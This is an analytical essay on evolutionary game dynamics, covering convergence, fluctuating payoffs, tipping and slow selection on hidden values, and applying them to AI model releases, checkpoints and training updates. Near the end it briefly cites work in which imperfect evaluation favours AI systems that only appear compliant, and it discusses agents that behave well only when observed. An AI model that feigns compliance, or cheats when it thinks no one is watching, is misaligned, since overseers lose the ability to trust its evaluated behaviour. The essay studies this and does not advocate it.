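An impossibility theorem needs only one game where each rule fails, and the games in these proofs are often elaborate constructions that may be very rare. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) studies games with many players, few actions per player, and no player who is ever indifferent between two actions. Among those with a pure equilibrium, a simple rule reaches one with probability 1 in all but an exponentially small fraction. In nearly all of these games, a chain of best replies leads to an equilibrium from any combination of actions that isn't already one. The result doesn't establish how long the chain is, so it answers Hart and Mas-Colell but not the lower bounds on time.

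This picture is much more optimistic than Pangallo and colleagues', although both studies are about typical games. The results differ because large games with many players and few actions have many routes to equilibrium, whereas cycles dominate in large games with two players and many actions.

It's also unclear whether real games resemble random ones. Pangallo and colleagues compare their work with Robert May's in the 1970s, which showed that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable. Many real ecosystems have lasted a long time, so they presumably differ from typical random ones, and ecologists are still trying to work out why. Cycles might be rarer in markets, auctions and elections than in random games because people design their rules, but Pangallo and colleagues don't think this is obvious. For a particular game, anyone who knows the payoffs well enough to list the best replies can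 learn more from that list than from either kind of theorem.

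## What happens when payoffs change before the population has adjusted?

The convergence times given so far assume that payoffs stay the same until the population reaches equilibrium. If payoffs change sooner, the outcome depends on how the convergence time compares with the environment time, the number of generations for which payoffs stay roughly fixed.

Near a stable equilibrium the comparison is simple. If the distance to equilibrium shrinks at a rate r per generation and payoffs stay fixed for T generations, the population closes a fraction

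1 − exp(−rT)

of the gap before the payoffs change. For r = 0.05:

| Environment time T | rT | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 generations | 0.1 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 20 | 1 | 63% |
| 60 | 3 | 95% |

Many populations adjust more slowly than this. In the Hawk–Dove game with a background reward of 100, r is about 0.005, so five generations close only 2.4% of the gap. The formula also overestimates how fast a type grows when it starts out rare. If a type has a steady advantage of 0.05 and starts at 1% of the population, its log-odds rise by 0.25 in five generations, and its share reaches only 1.3%.

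### Payoffs that rise and fall

Suppose that payoffs change in a regular cycle, so that the equilibrium θ swings up and down like a sine wave. If the population always moves towards the current equilibrium at a rate proportional to the distance,

dx/dt = r(θ − x),

then x swings with the same period as θ, but less widely and with a delay. With r = 0.05 again:

| Length of the cycle | Population's swing relative to the equilibrium's | Delay |
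|---|---|---|
| 1,000 generations | 99% | 20 generations |
| 100 | 62% | 14 |
| 10 | 8% | 2.4 |

In the first row, the population tracks the moving equilibrium closely. In the middle row, it lags behind, and the equilibrium computed from the current payoffs would often be very different from the current population. In the last row, the population barely responds to the cycle and stays near the average.

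Wilke, Ronnewinkel and Martinetz, in *Molecular Evolution in Time-Dependent Environments*, found the same three regimes in a model of self-copying molecules, where the best sequence's replication rate rises and falls. They compare the population to a low-pass filter, which lets slow signals through and blocks fast ones. Their molecules also make copying errors, and above some error rate selection can no longer keep the best sequence common. This threshold depends only on the average replication rate when the cycle is fast, but it moves when the cycle is slow. At some error rates, a slow cycle therefore makes the population alternate between clustering around the best sequence and spreading out into random ones.

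### When averaging the payoffs gives the wrong answer

Under the continuous replicator equation, replacing fast-changing payoffs with their averages is exactly right only in the limit of infinitely fast change. Allahverdyan and Hu (2009), in *Replicators in Fine-grained Environment*, worked out what happens at high but finite speeds. The shares of the strategies wobble slightly in response to the payoffs, about a quarter of a cycle late. If different payoffs peak at different times, the effects of these wobbles don't cancel out over a cycle. With two strategies, the average share x of the first follows

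dx/dt = x(1 − x)[A − Bx − Cx(1 − x)].

Here A − Bx is the first strategy's advantage under averaged payoffs, and C is the correction, which shrinks as the cycle gets faster. Suppose A = 0.02 and B = 0.01. The first strategy then does better on average whatever its share, so it would take over if payoffs were fixed at their averages. But if C is 0.1, which requires payoff swings much larger than these averages, every population that starts with less than 87% of the first strategy ends up with about 23%.

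The correction disappears if only one payoff varies, or if all of them rise and fall together. A possible natural example of fast-changing payoffs is a land snail species whose shells are brown, pink or yellow. Predators find the brown and pink snails harder to see in spring and the yellow ones harder to see in summer and autumn, and a snail lives through seven or eight of these yearly cycles. Allahverdyan, Babajanyan and Hu (2019), in *Polymorphism in rapidly-changing cyclic environment*, add that the starting season can decide the outcome for populations near a boundary between basins, such as the 87% above.

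Averages can mislead even more when generations don't overlap, because growth factors then multiply from one generation to the next. *Unfair and Anomalous Evolutionary Dynamics from Fluctuating Payoffs* (Stollmeier and Nagler, 2018) compares a population whose growth factor alternates between 1 and 1.1 with one whose factor alternates between 0.6 and 1.5. Both factors average 1.05, but over two generations the first population grows by 10% and the second shrinks by 10%.

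One example is a prisoner's dilemma with a background payoff of 10. Cooperators get an additional 3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Defectors get an additional 4 against a cooperator and an average of 2 against another defector, with the latter alternating between 2 + σ and 2 − σ each generation. When nearly everybody defects, a rare cooperator's total payoff is always 11, while a defector's alternates between 12 + σ and 12 − σ. Over two generations, defectors therefore grow as if they had a constant payoff of √(144 − σ²), which is below 11 once σ is above 4.8. Cooperators can then invade, and the two strategies coexist, even though defecting has a higher average payoff against either kind of opponent. In a Hawk–Dove game that settles at two thirds hawks under constant payoffs, large enough fluctuations around the same averages left doves in the majority.

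Random changes can have a similar effect. *Diffusion Dynamics on the Coexistence Subspace in a Stochastic Evolutionary Game* (Popovic and Peuckert, 2018) models three species. One reproduces only in the cold, another only in the heat, and a generalist reproduces in both, but half as well as the specialist in either. The temperature at each birth is random. If 60% of births happen in the cold, we would predict from the average payoffs that the cold specialist takes over. But in the model, a large population keeps all three species for a long time, and the cold specialist's share of the population is about 20 percentage points higher than the heat specialist's. Heat specialists persist because they compete only with generalists for births in the heat, however common cold specialists are.

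### Seasons in a finite population

In *Seasonal Floquet states in a game-driven evolutionary dynamics* (2015), Tkachenko, Thingna and colleagues found a case where the usual equations for large populations predict the wrong kind of behaviour. In their game, males can be faithful or philandering, and females can insist on a long courtship or not. With constant payoffs, the populations circle an even split until one strategy takes over by chance, as in the similar game Denisov and colleagues simulated. Tkachenko and colleagues made one of the males' payoffs and one of the females' rise and fall by half a unit over the year.

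The large-population equations predict that this only moves the shares in a small loop around the even split once a year. But simulated populations of 200 males and 200 females spent most of their time far from the even split, near states where one sex has almost lost one of its strategies, and took two years to repeat their path. The average shares across many simulated populations still roughly followed the small loop, because populations at opposite points of the two-year cycle cancelled out in the average.

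The populations moved even closer to the edge when they had more than 200 members of each sex, so this doesn't look like an error that shrinks as populations grow. But Tkachenko and colleagues chose a length of year that gave a sharp contrast, and other lengths may give a milder one.

### When history matters

A temporary change in payoffs can have a permanent effect if it lasts long enough to move the population into another basin. Suppose half of a population hunts stag, and under the usual payoffs everyone would eventually hunt hare. The payoff for hare then falls from 3 to 1 for a while. Stag hunting now has the higher payoff, and its share passes 75% after 0.75 units of time, or roughly 75 generations with a background payoff of 97. Everyone eventually hunts stag if the payoffs return to normal after that point, and hare if they return before it.

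Stollmeier and Nagler found a related effect in a game whose payoffs alternate. For a range of fluctuation sizes, the game has two stable outcomes, so a population's state can depend on whether the fluctuations had been growing or shrinking.

History also affects how soon a population leaves an equilibrium that has become unstable. Suppose a type starts at 1% of the population with a disadvantage of 0.05, and its position improves steadily, so that it has no disadvantage at generation 100 and an advantage of 0.05 at generation 200. According to equilibrium analysis, the type can invade from generation 100. By then its share has fallen to 0.08%, and it doesn't get back to 1% until generation 200. It reaches half the population at about generation 270. A longer period of disadvantage would have made the delay longer. *Rate and memory effects in bifurcation-induced tipping* (2023) studies such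 delays in general and finds that they can depend on the speed of the change as well as on the system's past.

### Following a moving target

Payoffs can also keep changing in the same direction. Suppose the equilibrium θ moves at a constant speed k per generation, and the population follows it at rate r. The lag L = θ − x then changes at the rate

dL/dt = k − rL.

Suppose changing payoffs move the target by k per generation, and the population closes its lag L behind the target at a rate of rL per generation. The lag grows until rL equals k, so the steady lag is k/r. With k = 0.02 and r = 0.05, the steady lag is 0.4, which puts the population where the target was 20 generations earlier.

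The lag builds up over time, so a small lag doesn't show that a population is keeping pace. After five generations the lag is only 0.09, but the target has moved by only 0.1 and the population by 0.012.

Biologists use this model for traits such as birds' egg-laying date, whose best value shifts as the climate warms. *Eco‐evolutionary community turnover following environmental change* uses Michael Lynch and Russell Lande's version, in which the lag is kV_S/V_G. V_G is the genetic variation in the trait, and V_S is larger when selection is weaker. The adjustment rate r is therefore V_G/V_S, so populations track the best value more closely when they have more genetic variation and selection is stronger.

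A lag reduces everyone's fitness by an amount roughly proportional to k², and above some critical speed the population shrinks until it dies out. (The replicator equation can't show this because it describes only each type's share of the population.) *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) explains that these extinctions usually happen because even the best-adapted individuals are too far from the target, not because of a lack of genetic variation or Haldane's cost of selection. Very weak selection can be dangerous for the same reason: the population falls far behind before it responds strongly enough to keep up.

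Kopp and Matuszewski think the sustainable speed is usually at most about 0.1 standard deviations of the trait per generation. Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025) arrive at a lower figure in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*. They simulated about 120,000 populations of 1,000 individuals each, with characteristics based mostly on data from natural populations. In each simulation, they moved the best trait value at a speed of up to several standard deviations per generation. The median population died out after 141 generations. Only 5.1% survived all 240,000 generations, and the median speed among these was 0.03 standard deviations per generation. The survivors had unusually high mutation rates, and correcting for this gave 0.019. Pagel and colleagues conclude that most species can sustain no more than 0.02 to 0.04.

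Faster change is possible for a while. Experimenters have changed the number of bristles on fruit flies by about 0.2 standard deviations per generation for 75 to 90 generations, but they restored the population's size after each round of selection. Pagel and colleagues also left out phenotypic plasticity, individuals' ability to adjust to conditions without genetic change, which could raise the limit considerably.

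Some evidence suggests that wild populations lag behind changing conditions by a constant amount. *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* reports that selection on the timing of seasonal events such as breeding has been consistently present but hasn't grown stronger over time, which is what a constant lag would produce.

### Changing too fast

The steady lag k/r depends on the pull towards the target growing with distance. If the pull weakens far from the target, a population can fall further and further behind. Suppose the pull is rL/(1 + L²), where L is the lag. It is strongest at L = 1, where it equals r/2, so with r = 0.05 the population can follow a target that moves at up to 0.025 per generation. At a speed of 0.02, the lag settles at 0.5. At 0.026, it eventually grows without limit, but this is hard to notice at first because a ghost attractor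 keeps the lag between 0.5 and 1.5 for about 600 generations. *Adaptation to a changing environment* (2022) calls such critical speeds evolutionary tipping points, and describes earlier work in which populations collapsed abruptly with little warning.

One way to rule out this failure is to assume that the pull never weakens. *Multi-agent online learning in time-varying games* (Duvocelle, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2018) proves that certain learning rules stay close to a moving equilibrium in the long run if the games are strongly monotone. This roughly means that the pull grows at least in proportion to the distance from equilibrium. Many of the games in earlier sections, including the stag hunt, don't meet this condition.

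A fast change can cause a collapse that a slower change of the same size would not. Mathematicians call this rate-induced tipping. *A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction* (Hennessy, Popović and Sattar, 2026) gives an example with predators and prey in a shrinking habitat. The two species can coexist stably at every habitat size in the example, so an analysis of equilibria shows no danger. But predator numbers fall slowly, so if the habitat shrinks too fast, there are soon too many predators for the remaining prey. The prey then fall below the density they need to recover, and both species die out.

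Hennessy and colleagues calculate a critical speed of about 0.019 in their units. Both species survive at a speed of 0.01, when the whole change takes about 23 average predator lifetimes, but neither survives at 0.03, when it takes about 8 lifetimes.

The size of the change matters too. In *Rate-Induced Tipping in a Non-Uniformly Moving Habitat* (2026), a species survives any small enough shift of its habitat, however sudden, and only larger shifts have a critical speed. *Rethinking the Definition of Rate-Induced Tipping* (2021) gives a safety condition for systems with one variable, such as the share of a population using one of two strategies. Roughly, if every earlier equilibrium lies within the basin of every later one, the population will end up at the final equilibrium however fast the change, though the condition doesn't determine how long that takes.

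### Payoffs that the players change

In all these models the environment changes for outside reasons. Often the population itself changes the payoffs, for example when people overfish a lake. *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) credits Weitz and colleagues with an early model of this kind, which can produce oscillations. A simplified version shows why. Let x be the share of cooperators and n the quality of a shared resource, between 0 and 1. Cooperation pays when the resource is poor, and defection pays when it is rich:

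dx/dt = a·x(1 − x)(1 − 2n) and dn/dt = e·n(1 − n)(2x − 1).

Cooperators restore the resource, which then favours defectors, who deplete it again. Near the middle, one cycle takes 4π/√(ae) generations, or about 126 if a and e are both 0.1. At almost every moment, the current payoffs have a single equilibrium, either all cooperators or all defectors. The population moves toward that equilibrium but never reaches it, because the payoffs reverse first.

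If the resource responds immediately, the population can settle instead. In *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2026), the payoffs are a weighted average of two tables, one for a healthy environment and one for a degraded environment where defecting brings no extra gain. The weights depend directly on the share of cooperators. *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation* (2025) finds that immediate feedback can make cooperation stable where fixed payoffs would rule it out.

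However, a faster response from the environment can also make oscillations larger, as it did in the public goods game of *Nonlinear Public Goods Game in Dynamical Environments* (2025), where people contribute to a common pot.

Whether players' long-run average behaviour converges to equilibrium depends on how the payoffs change. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) studies a class of games that evolve along with their players and are equivalent to a generalised kind of zero-sum game. The players never settle, but their average behaviour still converges to the Nash equilibrium. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves that when a zero-sum game changes on a fixed periodic schedule, average behaviour can fail to converge to the equilibrium even if the equilibrium stays the same.

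### Do faster generations help?

Shorter generations let a population adjust sooner in calendar time, but this helps only if the environment doesn't speed up as well. Suppose the population changes at the rate

dx/dt = r·F(x, t/T),

where F describes how selection acts as the payoffs change, and T is the number of generations a given change takes. Measuring time in units of the environment's own change, u = t/T, turns this into

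dx/du = rT·F(x, u).

The two speeds now appear only as the product rT, so two populations with the same rT go through the same states as their payoffs change. Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2026) note in *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* that speeding up a population doesn't change its path when payoffs are fixed. Speeding it up does change the path when payoffs are changing.

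A population with one generation a year and r = 0.05 closes 22% of the gap to equilibrium if payoffs last five years. With ten generations a year, it would have 50 generations in that time and close 92%. But if payoffs then lasted only half a year, it would again have five generations and close 22%. Similarly, the lag behind a moving target, k/r, stays the same if k and r both double.

Shorter generations do help species keep up with climate change, because the rate of warming doesn't depend on how fast they breed. In a 60-year study, great tits' egg-laying dates moved earlier by 0.021 standard deviations per year. With two years per generation, that is about 0.04 standard deviations per generation, already at the top of the range Pagel and colleagues consider sustainable. They expect most species with generations longer than three or four years to struggle.

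When a population changes its own payoffs, speeding up the population is more likely to speed up the environment too. In the resource model, doubling both a and e halves the time each round takes but leaves the path unchanged. Faster AI releases could likewise bring AI no closer to equilibrium if each release also changes what users and competitors reward. To get closer, a population needs to adjust more in each generation, for instance through stronger selection or more variation, or have payoffs that stay fixed for more generations.

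## Why might selection act more slowly on values than on behaviour?

The models so far describe what individuals do and mostly leave out why they do it. The reasons matter for forecasting values because different motives can produce the same behaviour. For example, two traders might both deliver what they promised, one because a good reputation benefits them and the other because they value keeping promises. The first, an instrumental cooperator, would cheat if nobody could find out, while the second, an intrinsic cooperator, would still deliver.

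A trader's success depends on what she does, not her reasons. Selection can therefore favour one type over the other only when they act differently, which here means when they have a chance to cheat unnoticed. Suppose such chances make up 1% of all cases, and the instrumental type grows about 10% faster in them (a selection advantage of 0.1). Averaged over all cases, its advantage is only 0.001. By the log-odds rule, it needs about 4,600 generations to go from 1% to 50% in a population of intrinsic cooperators.

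| Share of cases where the types act differently | Average advantage | Generations from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1 | 46 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 460 |
| 1% | 0.001 | 4,600 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001 | 46,000 |

Behaviour can change much sooner than values. Suppose 98% of a population cheats openly and each of the two types of cooperator makes up 1%. If both types grow about 10% faster than the cheats per generation, more than 99% of the population cooperates after 100 generations. By then, the instrumental type's share of the cooperators has risen only from 50% to 52.5%.

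When an advantage is this small, chance can matter more than selection. In a Moran process with 100 individuals, half of each type, an advantage of 0.001 gives the instrumental type a 51% probability of taking over. Opportunities to cheat may also arise for everybody at once. If that happens in one generation out of a hundred, there is a 95% probability that five generations will pass without any selection between the two types.

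Rare temptations make selection slow only if they are also fairly small, because the average advantage depends on the stakes as well as on how often the types behave differently. If 1% of instrumental cooperators in each generation find an opportunity that multiplies their offspring by ten, the type as a whole grows 9% faster and goes from 1% to 50% of the population in about 53 generations.

Genes that an organism uses only under certain conditions provide some evidence of this dilution. Roberts and Josephs (2023), in *Weaker selection on genes with treatment-specific expression*, combined data on thale cress from more than 300 studies and 200 treatments. Genes active mainly under particular treatments had more protein-altering variation but no stronger signs of positive selection, a pattern that weaker selection would produce. *Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social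 genes in a microbe* reports extra variation in a microbe's social genes, and also in non-social genes that it uses only some of the time. This suggests that the extra variation comes from occasional use rather than from anything peculiar to social behaviour.

There is no selection between two types that never act differently. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, uses the term "behavioural alikes" for preferences that could lead to the same choice as maximising one's own fitness. Theorems about which preferences are stable have to make an exception for them. But preferences also guide people in situations that neither they nor their ancestors have met. If circumstances change so that the two traders act differently in half of all cases, with the same advantage as before in each, the 4,600 generations become 92. A population can therefore carry a mixture of values for a long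 time without its behaviour revealing it, and the mixture can suddenly start to affect behaviour when circumstances change.

### Models with two speeds

Economists usually take people's preferences as given. In the early 1990s, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari asked where preferences come from, using what is now called the indirect evolutionary approach. In this approach, preferences determine behaviour, behaviour determines fitness, and fitness determines which preferences spread. Güth and Yaari used it to show that a preference for punishing cheats can be evolutionarily stable.

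Calculating the fitness of a preference requires knowing how people with that preference behave. Researchers usually assume that behaviour reaches equilibrium for the current preferences before those preferences have changed noticeably. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) makes the same assumption about the spread of mistaken beliefs. Researchers in this area mostly look for stable combinations of preferences and behaviour, so their work reveals little about how long these combinations take to appear.

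*Preference Evolution, Two-Speed Dynamics, and Rapid Social Change* (Sandholm, 2001) models how biases and behaviour change over time. Each player has a personal bias towards one of two strategies. Someone with a bias of 1 towards hunting stag acts as if the payoff from stag were 1 higher than it is, but the extra 1 gives them no more offspring. Players instantly adjust their behaviour to suit their biases and what others are doing, while selection slowly changes how common each bias is. Biases that lead to the same strategy spread at the same rate.

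If x is the share of players using a strategy, it changes at the rate

dx/dt = (standard rate) / (1 − L·f).

The standard rate is how fast behaviour would change if players inherited strategies directly. L is the rate at which the strategy's payoff advantage changes as the strategy becomes more common, and f is the density of players who are close to indifferent. In the Hawk–Dove game used earlier, L is −2. If f is 0.2, so that about 2% of players have biases within a band 0.1 wide around the point of indifference, behaviour changes at 71% of the standard rate. In the stag hunt, L is 4, and with the same f behaviour changes at five times the standard rate.

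The difference comes from the players who are nearly indifferent between the two strategies. In hawk-dove, biases towards hawk spread when hawks do well, but the extra hawks make the strategy less attractive, and some of these players switch to dove. In the stag hunt, they join whichever strategy is growing. If f reaches 0.25, they set off a chain reaction and behaviour jumps, even though preferences are still changing gradually. Sandholm considers a version where behaviour can change only up to a maximum speed, which turns the jump into a short period of rapid change.

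So behaviour need not always change slowly in the two-speed model, but selection leaves many values untouched. In Hawk–Dove, behaviour approaches the usual equilibrium and no bias ever dies out. In a stag hunt that ends with everybody hunting hare, selection eliminates only people whose bias towards stag is above 3, because they would hunt stag even alone. Someone with a bias of 2 hunts hare like everyone else and has just as many offspring.

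### When ways of learning evolve

In Binmore and Samuelson's learning model, agents abandon a strategy when its payoff falls below their aspiration level. In a "two-tiered" version of the model, the aspiration level also evolves, but much more slowly than play.

If the random shocks to payoffs in the model are normally distributed, lower aspirations always displace higher ones. Suppose nearly everybody hunts stag for a payoff of 4, hunting hare yields 3, and the shocks have a standard deviation of 1. With an aspiration level of 4, an agent who reviews her strategy abandons stag 50% of the time and hare 84% of the time. With an aspiration level of 2, she abandons stag 2% of the time and hare 16%. The less ambitious agent abandons both strategies less often, but her rate for hare is a much larger multiple of her rate for stag.

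This advantage is also reduced in a settled population, because almost everybody already uses the better strategy. If people who abandon a strategy end up with the worse one 1% of the time, the agent with the higher aspiration spends 0.6% of her time hunting hare, and the agent with the lower aspiration spends 0.14%. Their average payoffs differ by about 0.1%. If offspring are proportional to payoffs, the lower aspiration level takes roughly 4,000 generations to spread from 1% to 50% of the population.

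Binmore and Samuelson find which aspiration levels can displace others, but they don't explicitly model this path. They show that sufficiently low aspirations with normally distributed shocks lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium. If extreme shocks are more common than under a normal distribution, aspirations stop falling at some level, and either equilibrium may survive. They worry that learning rules could take even longer to evolve than the ultralong run, which would make their evolution irrelevant. But their argument requires only that the population spend most of its time near some equilibrium, which is already true in the long run. Learning rules could therefore evolve before a rare jump between equilibria occurs.

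A learning rule can also gain an advantage by changing what others do. In *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025) let players' sensitivity to payoffs evolve. Sensitivity keeps increasing in most prisoner's dilemmas, but in a version of Hawk–Dove it stops at a finite value. When a noisy learner is in the equilibrium she likes less, trying the other strategy lowers her payoff by only 0.1, so she does it 45% of the time. A more sensitive partner then tends to give way. At the equilibrium she prefers, she would lose 0.5 by deviating and does so only 27% of the time. The pair therefore spends more time in the equilibrium she prefers.

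### When two speeds are not enough

The two-speed assumption fails if preferences change before behaviour has settled. Suppose 76% of a population of learners start out hunting stag. Stag hunters eventually earn 1 more than hare hunters, but after one unit of time they earn only 0.08 more. If selection acts then, a preference for stag spreads far more slowly than its equilibrium payoff would suggest. In games where learning stalls or cycles, selection may never act on equilibrium payoffs.

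Such overlap is most likely when people pass preferences on by teaching or imitation. Roca and colleagues point out that in cultural evolution, selection can happen on nearly the same timescale as the interactions that determine payoffs. Couto and colleagues discuss some earlier simulations in which strategies and learning noise evolve at the same rate. Players in those simulations don't keep their way of learning for long, so the simulations can't show whether a better learner would outperform others over time.

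### When values gain a stronger advantage

The dilution calculation assumes that other people treat both traders alike. If people can see a trader's values, they may respond to those values even when both traders would act the same way. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) describes two effects of caring about others. The direct effect on one's own behaviour usually lowers one's payoff, but the effect on how others respond can raise it.

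Selection on values can be slow because a value may raise fitness only slightly. In one of Alger's games, two people work together, and each person's effort makes the other's more productive. If x is your effort and y your partner's, your fitness can be (10 + y/2)x − x². Two people who maximise their own fitness each get 44.4. Someone who also gives a third as much weight to her partner's fitness works harder, and a selfish partner who knows this works harder too, so she gets 44.6. Such altruists can invade, and a weight of one third is evolutionarily stable among weights of this sort, but altruists take about 970 generations to grow from 1% to 50% of the population. Visible values can also favour spite, as when people fish in the same lake and each person's catch reduces the other's, because people hold back when they can see that their partner is greedy.

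Visible values can have a much larger effect when people use them to decide whether to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. Suppose some people value cooperating with others who share that value, recognise one another, and defect against everybody else. They get 3 with their own kind and 1 otherwise, while ordinary defectors always get 1. With no background payoff, their share grows from 1% to 50% in about 55 generations, but from 10% to 50% in only seven, because they rarely meet one another when they are few.

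Mimics can exploit this. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) explains that results based on visible preferences may not hold if people can signal a preference for cooperation and then defect. Once half the population are genuine cooperators, those cooperators earn 2 on average, while a rare mimic earns 2.5. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, find a similar problem in a model of AI systems, where strong penalties combined with imperfect evaluation can favour apparent compliance.

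Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya analysed both visible and hidden preferences. As Possajennikov summarises in *Two-Speed Evolution of Strategies and Preferences In Symmetric Games* (2004), only efficient outcomes can be stable when players know each other's preferences, and only Nash equilibria of the underlying game can be stable when they don't. Efficient outcomes give the players the highest fitness they can get by acting alike. Even visible preferences don't guarantee efficiency if people can also choose their partners. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), selfish preferences and preferences for efficient outcomes can each fail to prevail.

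Hidden values can still gain an advantage if people with similar values meet unusually often. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, show that selection then favours people who care partly about their own payoff and partly, as a moral concern, about what they would get if everyone acted as they do. The stable weight on the moral concern equals the extra probability of meeting one's own kind. In the stag hunt, somebody who gives it a weight of more than three quarters hunts stag even when nobody else does. With random matching in a large population, the stable weight is zero. But Sandholm describes work by Steffen Huck and Jörg Oechssler in which a hidden preference for rejecting greedy offers spreads when people interact in small groups.

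Intrinsic cooperators may also do better because instrumental ones make mistakes. Suppose cheating raises a trader's expected number of offspring by 10% if it goes unnoticed and halves it if the trader is caught. If traders who think they are safe get caught more than one time in six, cheating lowers their expected number of offspring overall, and selection favours the intrinsic type. Selection is still slow, because the two types behave differently only in the 1% of cases where the instrumental type cheats. With a one in two chance of getting caught, the intrinsic type needs about 2,300 generations to go from 1% to 50% of the population.

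An instrumental cooperator has to work out whether to cheat in every case, including the 99% where she decides to cooperate. If this slows her growth by 1%, it outweighs her original advantage of 0.001 from successful cheating, and the intrinsic type goes from 1% to 50% of the population in about 510 generations. If it slows her growth by 10%, the same change takes about 46 generations.

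## What counts as a generation for AI systems, and how much can change in one?

Whether 46 generations is a long time depends on how long a generation lasts. For AI systems, a generation here means one round in which systems vary, only some survive, and the survivors pass on their traits. At least five processes roughly fit that definition, and they run at the same time at very different speeds. In the table, "weights" are the numbers that training adjusts, which determine how a model behaves.

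| Round | What varies | What selects | What the next round inherits | Rough pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New model family** | Design, training data, methods | The developer's experiments and budget | Code, data and know-how | Several months to a year or more |
| **Point release** | Further training, size, price | The developer, then customers | Often an existing model | Weeks to months |
| **Choice of checkpoint** | Copies saved during training | The developer's tests | All the weights of the chosen copy | Probably a few times per release |
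| **Training update** | The model's outputs | A reward or error measure | The adjusted weights | Often thousands per training run |
| **Users switching** | The models on offer | Users | Nothing directly, but the developer gains income and data | At any time |

Five generations could therefore mean about five years of new model families or a few minutes of training.

### Releases and what passes between them

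Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reported that it was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, which works out at roughly one every 16 days. Neon scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' general index, one point more than Gemini 4 Carbon, and cost about 17% less per task. Flagship models can take much longer. In early September, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google had expected to release in June, still hadn't appeared.

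Counting releases can overstate the number of generations. Google's comparison, reproduced on Willison's weblog, recommends Carbon for the hardest long projects, Neon for deep reasoning, and a third model, Hydrogen, for speed. Google offers them side by side, so they look more like members of one generation than three successive generations.

The descent is clearer for Gemini 3.5 Flash. It is "based on" Gemini 3 Flash, which is itself based on Gemini 3 Pro, according to the model card cited in *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*. Google disclosed too little to show whether it copied the older model's weights or trained a new model to imitate the older one. This matters for values because a copy starts with all of the old model's dispositions, including any that nobody tested, while an imitator can learn them only from the old model's outputs.

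Models' abilities change quickly between releases. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures them by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the doubling time of METR's horizons changed by less than 10% in every reanalysis tried, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

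Progress also seems to have sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a separate METR report on the AI company Anthropic. The report put recent progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

These figures measure what models can do, not what they value. They matter for selection mainly because a model that can work alone for a day faces situations that a model limited to an hour never does, and different behaviour may be favoured in those situations. If each model family counts as a generation, payoffs may stay roughly fixed for only about one generation.

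### Choosing checkpoints and switching models

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and choose which to develop further or release. If the checkpoints' test scores follow a normal distribution, the top checkpoint out of ten will on average score 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the top one out of a hundred 2.5. How much choosing the top scorer shifts a value depends on how closely that value correlates with the score. With a correlation of 0.1, picking the best of ten shifts the value by only 0.15 standard deviations on average, and the best of a hundred by 0.25.

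Checkpoints of one model may not differ much. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two unnamed models in a METR chart had the same dates as public models, and inferred that they were different checkpoints of those models. Their scores differed from the public models' by about three weeks' worth of progress. This is a guess from a chart, and the scores measure ability, so values could differ by more or less.

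Users select among finished models. Artificial Analysis found that Neon scored 59 on a test of coding agents at an average cost of $6.86 per task, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at $12.61. Cost differences like this give users a strong reason to switch that has nothing to do with values. When only a few models compete, the values of the cheapest good model can spread just because users choose it for its price.

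Such contests may also end early. If the ratio of a model's users to its rival's grows by 10% a week, the model takes about 48 weeks to go from 1% of their combined users to half. At its autumn pace, Google would release about twenty more models in that time. A contest between two particular models therefore usually can't continue for years, even if their companies keep competing.

### Training as selection

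Training updates are much more frequent than releases, and there is an exact mathematical link between one kind of update and selection. Imagine a model that gives response i to some question with probability xᵢ and receives reward uᵢ for it. Under the exponential weights rule described earlier, which computer scientists also call multiplicative weights, an update with step size δ changes the probabilities to

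xᵢ(new) = xᵢ e^(δuᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼ e^(δuⱼ).

The denominator is the same for every response, so it cancels when one response is compared with another, and ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) rises by exactly δ(uᵢ − uⱼ). This is the log-odds rule for steady selection, with δ(uᵢ − uⱼ) as the selection advantage s. When δ is small, e^(δu) is close to 1 + δu, and the change in xᵢ is approximately

δxᵢ(uᵢ − ū),

where ū is the average reward. Dividing by δ and letting δ shrink to zero gives the replicator equation. The link works in the other direction too. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos point out that their discrete model of biological reproduction is mathematically the same as a learning algorithm, the linear version of multiplicative weights, which multiplies each share by 1 + δu instead of e^(δu).

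The "population" can be the set of responses a single model might give. If each update gives the better response an advantage of 0.01, its share grows from 1% to 50% in 460 updates, and from one in a million to 50% in 1,382. A training run of 10,000 updates is long enough for both changes, and that run may be only part of the work on one point release.

### Why training can stall

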